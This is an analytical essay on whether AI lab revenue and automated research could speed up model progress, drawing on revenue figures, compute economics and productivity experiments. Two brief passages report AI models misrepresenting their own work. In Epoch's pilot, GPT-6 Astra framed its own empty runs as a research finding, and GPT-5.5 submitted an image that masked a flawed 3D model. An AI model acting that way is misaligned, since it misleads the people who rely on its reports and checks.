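Suppose a small coding task is worth $30 to a company. An agent's attempt costs $3, and checking it takes $12 of an employee's time. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, an attempt is worth $12 on average and costs $15, so the company doesn't use the agent. At 60%, the attempt is worth $18, and the company starts paying for it. At 80%, it is worth $24, but the company has no more tasks than before, so the lab earns no more unless it raises its price. Revenue can therefore jump when models become good enough for a large group of tasks, then grow slowly until they are good enough for another large group.

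Customers keep much of AI's value. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Anthropic's coding tools could do an hour-long task for about $0.30, when hiring a person to do it would cost $30. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found people get much more benefit from chatbots than AI companies earn.

A better model can reduce what a customer pays. On one test of professional tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 15 percentage points higher than its predecessor at about a third of the cost per task, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半* (吕, 2026). A customer with the same amount of such work would pay OpenAI about a third as much. OpenAI's revenue would rise only if customers gave the model more than three times as much work.

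### From income back to compute

In the research loop, better methods make a more capable model, which helps find better methods, so the loop doesn't depend on revenue. Cunningham and colleagues add two channels that do. In one, a more capable model earns more money, which the lab spends on training compute and data for the next model. In the other, the lab spends the money on experiments and research agents to find better methods. The strengths of all three channels add up, so progress can keep accelerating even if the research loop is too weak to sustain this by itself.

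A rough calculation shows how much revenue could add. Let v be the fraction by which one extra ECI point raises a lab's revenue. With Cunningham and colleagues' values, the total strength is

0.09 × 6.5 + v × 6.5 + v × 6.5 × 2/3

The first term is the research loop, which uses their estimate that each point makes research 9% more productive. The second is training compute, and the third is research compute. The calculation leaves out data. It assumes that the lab buys compute in proportion to its revenue, that chip prices stay constant, and that compute has a weight of two-thirds in research effort.

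| Revenue gained per ECI point | Research loop | Through training compute | Through research compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 4% | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| 8% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 1.45 |

The total passes one when each point raises revenue by just under 4%. If each point raises research effort by only 3%, as the polls of Anthropic's staff suggest, it has to raise revenue by a little over 7% for the total to pass one.

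*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole economy. In its model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or runaway growth, within six years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the condition more simply, saying that each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

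Cunningham and colleagues' equations apply to a single company as well as to a country. A lab is small compared with the economy, so it can double its revenue and its chips while national output hardly changes. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, it would total about 0.2% of US output.

A single company can also buy more chips without raising their price much, but the price rises more when every lab is buying. Todd reports that the price of renting chips had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months of early 2026. After that 30% rise, a lab that spends 50% more on compute gets only 15% more of it.

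For now, labs pay for much of their compute with investors' money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). That is nearly five times its third-quarter revenue. A better model can therefore help a lab raise money for chips before the model earns any revenue, if it leads investors to expect revenue later.

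Turning that money into working chips takes longer. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic更新招股书* that about $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, and about half of the total by the end of 2030. The revenue loop is therefore likely to be much slower than the research loop, which can start again as soon as researchers begin using a new checkpoint.

### How fast revenue has grown

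Todd adds up the revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because outsiders can't separate its sales from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

Todd points out that a shift in market share could explain this apparent acceleration. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one lab starts with $10 billion of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold a year. Although each lab's growth rate stays constant, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

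Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep its faster pace once it had caught up with OpenAI. It slowed in the third quarter. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the previous quarter. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50%, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At those rates, both companies' revenue would grow about fivefold in a year, close to the industry's pace in 2025.

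OpenAI's revenue growth has since slowed. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations.

In late September, however, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. The lower figure fits the quarterly results better. If revenue grew steadily through the third quarter, OpenAI earned about $3.8 billion in September, or $45 billion a year. Mills' sources may have counted revenue differently, since companies have no standard way to calculate such figures.

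### How much of the growth comes from capability

In 2025, frontier revenue grew 4.7-fold while the best ECI score rose by about 14 points, so revenue grew by about 12% for each point. For the combined loop to sustain itself, better models would have to account for between a third and nearly two-thirds of that growth. The rest could come from new products, more salespeople or more chips.

The timing suggests that revenue follows capability only loosely. Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the second quarter, although Fable 5, its first generally available Mythos-class model, came out only in June. Revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, even though Fable 5 was available for most of that quarter and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before.

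Lower prices explain little of that slowdown. According to Nolan, Anthropic says discounts and price cuts on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

A shortage of chips probably mattered more. In early 2026 Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised rate of 81-fold, and Todd had expected a chip shortage to end that growth. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes how Anthropic rents short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term supply. The company spent $5 billion on this in the third quarter, equal to about half its compute bill. A better model can't bring in much more revenue from customers the lab has no chips to serve. Mowshowitz nevertheless expects Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

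OpenAI's recent two months without growth are harder to interpret. The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and Forlini describes one early tester who recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. Customers compare a model with its rivals, so a lab can improve its models and still lose sales. But GPT-6.2 had been out for only about two weeks at the end of November, too short a time to explain both months.

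OpenAI had also halved the prices of several models in September and October. When a price falls by half, customers have to use the model twice as much for revenue to stay the same. Landymore reports that insiders blamed the flat revenue on customers not spending more, but those customers may still have been using the models much more.

Revenue also depends on products and sales. The Information links OpenAI's strong third quarter to its newer models and its business products, and Forlini reports that annualised revenue from business customers doubled in that quarter. OpenAI is also expanding into advertising, where income depends on audience size as well as model quality. None of these figures separates the effect of capability from other effects, so nobody can yet say whether each ECI point brings in the 4% to 7% more revenue that the loop would need.

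### How a lab divides its chips

A lab can use the same chip to serve customers, run an experiment or run an AI researcher. Anthropic already spends most of its compute budget on research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

Automated research makes it harder for a lab to choose between using chips for research and using them to serve customers. When people did all the research, extra chips were of limited use without more people to plan experiments. With capable agents, a lab can turn extra chips into extra researchers immediately, so using a chip to serve customers means giving up more research than before.

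Suppose a lab earns $1 billion a month after serving costs, and its next model will raise that to $1.5 billion. For one month, the lab moves a fifth of the chips that serve customers to research and loses $200 million in sales. If the next model arrives 15 days earlier as a result, the lab gains $250 million, which is half a month of the extra $500 million. It would break even if the model arrived 12 days earlier.

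| What happens | Sales lost | Gain from earlier models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next model arrives 15 days earlier | $200 million | $250 million | +$50 million |
| The same, but price competition halves what it adds | $200 million | $125 million | −$75 million |
| The same as the first row, but some customers leave, costing another $150 million | $350 million | $250 million | −$100 million |
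| The model after that, worth another $500 million a month, also arrives 15 days earlier | $200 million | $500 million | +$300 million |

The last row shows why a lab that believes in self-improvement might turn customers away. If each model helps the lab build the next one sooner, a month of extra research speeds up several later models. But the lab loses the sales now, and the benefit depends on feedback that nobody has measured well. A lab with weak demand loses few sales by moving chips to research, but it also has less revenue to buy more chips.

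### Using the best model first

A lab can also benefit from keeping a model to itself for a while. In a 5 September post that Liberty quotes, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux's team moved some plans forward by six months after it began using the model, and Sottiaux said it would ship the results at OpenAI's developer conference instead of in mid-2027.

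Sottiaux leads a product team, so the statement is better evidence for faster product development than for faster model research. It is also one manager's estimate. Still, customers pay for products, and six months is a long time in this industry.

Liberty asks whether such a private lead grows faster than it spreads to rivals. Three days after Sottiaux's post, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Agents produced it using an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", so OpenAI already had a better model by the time rivals could use Astra.

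The advantage depends on how much better the private model is than the best one rivals can buy. If it makes a lab's research 20% faster than its rivals' and the lab alone uses it for three months, the lab gains about 18 days of progress on them. If this happens with every model, the lead keeps growing unless rivals make up those 18 days between releases, for instance by copying the leader's methods or by using its model once it is released. Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, so Anthropic's rivals get some of the benefit of its models.

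Rivals can't buy some of the advantages a lab gains from automating research. Liberty reports that AI-written programs for OpenAI's own Jalapeño chip ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on selected tasks as programs by human experts. OpenAI is the first to benefit from the cheaper inference this allows. A lab also needs to learn how to organise thousands of agents, and rivals may take longer to learn this than to get access to a good model. But Liberty notes that AI techniques spread much faster than the know-how behind advanced chip factories, where a few companies have stayed ahead for years.

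Being first has not protected OpenAI from competitors so far. It created the market with ChatGPT in 2022, but Anthropic earned 1.7 times as much in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue then stayed flat for the two months after its private use of Astra. Google's Neon model is gaining market share, according to usage data Forlini cites, and in December Amazon released Ergo, its first open model. It is too early to know how much the products Astra helped build will earn.

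### Falling prices

People who doubt that a leader can keep its advantage can point to prices. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, give the prices of OpenAI's smallest model:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 |
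| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

In less than three months, the price of output tokens fell by 92%, while the model improved. Competition was at least part of the reason. Woolf points to OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost, in which Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese lab, without the July price cut. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's same-day releases on 22 September as part of a price war.

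Prices for the best models have risen. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in OpenAI's June range, cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. Astra, released in September, cost $10 and $50. Customers will evidently pay more for the best model, at least for difficult work.

That advantage can fade quickly. In late October, less than two months after Astra's release, OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Terra at a tenth of Astra's price. According to 吕, OpenAI claimed that Terra came close to its flagship on some tests, although the hardest coding tasks still needed a more expensive model. A lab that stays ahead can therefore charge a high price for the newest abilities, but it has to keep adding new ones as cheaper models catch up.

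Automated research may also do more to lower prices than to raise revenue. OpenAI credits its September price cuts to more efficient inference and to better caching, which reuses earlier computation. Agents can test such improvements at little cost, so several labs may find them at about the same time. If every lab can then serve a model at half the cost, competition will push them to pass much of the saving on to customers.

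### Limits from outside

Even a lab with plenty of demand may not get its chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. That total is less than a tenth of Anthropic's commitments alone, so opposition has not stopped the expansion, but it could delay the sites a particular lab is counting on.

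About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as partners' financing, finished facilities and regulators' approval, or include a right to cancel. Cape Fear Advisors' timeline shows only $4.3 billion of this arriving by September 2027. Until then, Anthropic relies partly on chips from SpaceX under agreements that either side can end from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX ended them before other capacity was ready, Anthropic would have to cut research, turn away customers or find chips elsewhere at short notice.

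Investors' patience matters most for OpenAI, which made an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, according to Landymore. Forlini reports that it expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. 吕 cites reports that the company could use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, which would leave about $233 billion to fund after this year. OpenAI has cut its latest funding target from $30 billion to $20 billion and is struggling to raise even that. In early December, however, Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their initial price, so investors seem to be distinguishing between the labs more than abandoning AI.

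Regulation could slow a lab's revenue without stopping its research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue growth and therefore the purchase of compute. But if a government delays only the public release of a model, the lab can still use it for research. The lab would then have a longer private lead over its rivals, but would depend on investors for longer to fund the research.

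## How much each new model raises productivity in other work

Most studies of AI at work compare people who use it with people who don't. *Queue & AI* (2026) cites a review that found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in randomised trials and 15% to 30% in studies at real workplaces. These figures are little help to a customer who already uses AI and wants to know what the next model will add. METR's pilot compared two models directly, but on AI research, and few researchers have done the same for other jobs.

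### Experiments with models of different strength

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two such experiments. In the first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or without AI. With a model trained on ten times as much compute, translators worked 12.3% faster and earned 16.1% more per minute. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

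The second experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), covered over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali again assigned each person one of 13 models or none. The tasks included revising a financial report, analysing a statistical test and making presentation slides. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 if expert graders scored it at least five out of seven.

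Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%. A tenfold increase in training compute reduced it by about 6%, but that estimate is very uncertain, because chance would produce a result this large about 31% of the time if compute had no effect. Merali attributes 44% of the yearly gain to better methods and the rest to compute, but this split is just as uncertain.

Even the 8% probably overstates what a new model adds for someone who already has an older one. Merali fitted a single trend to all the participants and treated those without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The trend therefore mixes the benefit of newer models with the benefit of having AI at all. Even if all 13 models had saved people the same amount of time, the trend would still have sloped downwards.

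The benefit of having any AI looks much larger in the same experiment, at 81% more base pay per minute. But that figure is an average of individual rates, so a few very fast workers can raise it a lot. If two people both take 25 minutes on a $15 task, they each earn 60 cents a minute. If one takes five minutes and the other 45, their average time is the same, but their average rate is $1.67 a minute. A few fast workers may have raised the 81% figure in this way, because people without AI took around 25 minutes per task, close to the average of about 26 for all participants.

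A single release raises productivity only slightly. If an 8% yearly gain is split evenly among the six models that each became Anthropic's best in 2026, each one saves about 1.4%, or 20 seconds of a 25-minute task. If automated research doubled the pace of progress and the number of releases stayed the same, each would save about 40 seconds.

Merali's participants used ordinary chatbots with text input and little access to tools, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that labs sell now. This limitation matters most for tasks that needed several steps in other software, where newer models saved only 4.8% a year, too little to distinguish from zero, compared with 10.7% a year on analysis and writing.

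### Better answers, same finished work

Merali also had experts grade, on a seven-point scale, what the models wrote on their own for the analysis and writing tasks. The average grade rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute. The best models scored above six, while people without AI averaged 3.5.

People working with AI scored about 4.35 on average, whichever model they had. They improved on the drafts of weak models, but with strong models they handed in work that was worse than the model's own answer. On average they missed the bonus, which they could probably have earned by submitting the best models' answers unchanged.

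Merali concludes that users lower the quality of good output towards their own level. Alternatively, participants may have given the models poorer instructions than the researcher did. In either case, a stronger model helped these users work faster but didn't improve the quality of their work.

This applies only while a person has to work on the model's output before the product is finished. If it applied everywhere, it would seriously limit the value of new models, but a customer who can safely use the model's answer directly gets the whole improvement.

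### Agents on whole jobs

More recent tests give agents complete pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to a professional's. When the test came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

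Part of the rise since the first results comes from better tools. The newer agents could operate over 30 professional programs, work for up to 24 hours and revise their work after criticism from a second agent. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had these advantages, so comparing them gives a better measure of the difference between models. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, to allow for its higher price.

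The share of projects done to a professional standard nearly doubled between these two releases, a much bigger gain than 1.4%. But a client with 100 such projects would still have to inspect all of Fable 5's attempts and reject 84 of them, compared with 92 for the earlier release.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, the best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

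A manager who read only Astra's conclusions could easily miss some of its mistakes. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That was five points above Astra's score, or about four months of progress at the recent pace of the public frontier. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. The newer models could be much better than the earlier ones and still fall short of that standard, but Epoch still couldn't hand the work over to them.

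Before the October results, Fable 5.1 could already make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work.

A new model can also be much faster than its predecessor without being much more reliable. On a test of office work done through a computer's ordinary screens and menus, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task and scored 65.7%, while its successor, Astra, took about 40 minutes and scored 72.6%. The time fell by almost half, while the gap to a perfect score shrank by only a fifth.

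Customers may notice little difference from a new model on easier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, argues that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for long or difficult tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, add that its price is already too high to justify for many tasks. Their test concentrates on fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, finance and biology, and leaves out others such as government and real estate.

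### Surveys and national figures

Surveys of workers show smaller savings than the experiments do. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), people who had used generative AI in the previous week reported working 3.8% less time because of it, or about an hour and a half less in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the saving was 1.4%, or 34 minutes.

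Savings varied widely around the average. About half of users saved almost no time, some saved more than 20%, and a few took longer than before. We can't tell from such a survey whether the people who saved nothing had weak models, had unsuitable jobs or didn't know how to use the tools.

Scientists report much larger savings. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 American and British scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. If scientists already have more ideas for experiments than they can run, a model that suggests ideas faster mostly lengthens the backlog.

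Executives report smaller effects than workers do. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 5,000 executives, and nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment so far. This is compatible with the workers' answers. If a company of 100 people saves 1.4% of its working time, it gains the equivalent of 1.4 employees, but the gain is spread over everyone's week and an executive could easily miss it.

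In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%. That increase came from spending on construction and equipment, so it would have appeared even if nobody had become more productive by using AI. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

National accounts also miss some of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) study the value that people get from AI without paying for it. If a new model lets a free chatbot explain a medical letter more clearly, the user is better off, but the accounts don't include the gain because no one paid for it. A new model could therefore be worth more to the public than output figures suggest.

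Merali nevertheless expects AI to raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years. The calculation takes the average gain halfway through the decade, 175%, and uses a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu:

share of tasks exposed to AI × gain on each task × labour's share of costs = 0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 ≈ 20%

The gain on each task looks too high. Acemoglu's formula uses the cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who becomes 175% more productive does the same task in 36% of the time, a saving of 64%. With that saving, the formula gives about 7%.

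Merali also assumes that using AI is profitable on every exposed task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Acemoglu's estimate that AI can profitably automate only 4.6% of all tasks. Using that estimate would reduce Merali's result to less than 2%. The 4.6% figure is from 2024 and is probably too low for today's models.

The same formula gives a rough value for one more year of model progress. A saving of 8% on every exposed task would add about 0.9% to output, or 0.2% with Acemoglu's smaller share. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, these numbers would roughly double. That would be a large gain for a whole economy, but far smaller than a doubling of progress at a lab might suggest.

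### Speed and reliability

Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a monthly market report. A model can do six hours of that work in 20 minutes, but the analyst then spends two hours checking the output against the sources and one hour correcting it. The other four hours of work don't change.

| Model | Analyst's own part | Model's part | Checking and correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
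| None | 10 h | 0 | 0 | 10 h |
| First model | 4 h | 20 min | 3 h | 7 h 20 min |
| Twice as fast | 4 h | 10 min | 3 h | 7 h 10 min |
| Half as many mistakes | 4 h | 20 min | 2 h 30 min | 6 h 50 min |
| Reliable enough to need no check | 4 h | 20 min | 0 | 4 h 20 min |

Doubling the model's speed saves only ten minutes. Halving its mistakes saves half an hour, because the analyst still has to read everything to find the rest. Removing the need to check saves three hours. After that, better models can save at most another 20 minutes until they can do some of the analyst's remaining four hours of work.

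How reliable a model must be before people can stop checking its work depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose an undetected error in a report does as much harm as losing 60 hours of work, and a three-hour check would find any error. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 3/60, or 5%. If a new model lowers that chance from 20% to 10%, the analyst still has to spend three hours checking each report.

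The gain is small when the error rate is just below 5%. At 4%, skipping the check saves three hours but undetected errors lose 2.4 hours on average, so the company gains only about half an hour. At 1%, it gains 2.4 hours. Productivity therefore jumps only if one generation takes the model well past the threshold. If several small releases cover the same distance, productivity barely rises at first and then grows steadily.

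A model can be much less reliable and still be useful when its work is easy to check. Epoch can use a model that makes acceptable charts only most of the time, because a designer can see a bad one at a glance. The analyst's report may not be much harder to produce than a chart, but it needs a far better model because it is harder to check.

Labs might also automate the checking, but this is not simple. The Remote Labor Index built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed about as many of older models' projects as human judges did. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not match the crude 3D model it had made. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. Better models can therefore make a customer's checks slower, because their failures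 look more like good work.

### Rare failures that delay everything else

Average times can also be misleading. *Queue & AI* describes a workflow in which AI makes the typical task faster but makes very slow ones more common, such as when someone has to correct a mistake the AI presented confidently. While an employee deals with a slow case, all the other work waits.

Suppose requests reach one employee at random, on average every 40 minutes, and the employee handles them in order. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the employee starts on a request:

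average of the squared task times / [2 × (average gap between requests − average task time)]

Squaring the times gives long tasks a great deal of weight.

| How tasks go | Average task | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, 30 minutes each | 30 min | 45 min |
| With AI, 90% take 10 minutes and 10% take 150 | 24 min | 73 min |
| Newer model, the easy 90% take 5 minutes | 19.5 min | 55 min |
| Newer model, only 5% take 150 minutes | 17 min | 27 min |

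The first AI model reduces average task time by a fifth, but customers wait longer than when the employee worked by hand. Halving the number of bad cases fixes this, but doubling the model's speed on easy cases doesn't fully fix it. A company that measures only time per task would see an improvement in every row and might not understand why customers were complaining.

### Whether to switch

Switching to a new model is worthwhile only if the model saves more time than the switch takes. Suppose a team of ten completes 160 tasks each working day, each taking 25 minutes, and needs 40 hours to test a new model and adjust its instructions. If the model saves 20 seconds per task, the team recovers those hours after about 45 working days. If a new best model comes out every two months, the next one will have arrived by then.

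The team does better by skipping two releases and adopting the third, which saves about a minute per task and makes up for the same testing in 15 days. Customers like this would get little benefit from more frequent releases, even if each one were an improvement. They would benefit if automated research made each model much better or made models easier to swap.

A team has more reason to test every release when models are almost reliable enough for its work. It can't predict when one will be reliable enough from Merali's yearly average or a general score such as the ECI. But it could keep a set of its own past tasks, as Epoch does, and run each new model on them until one passes.
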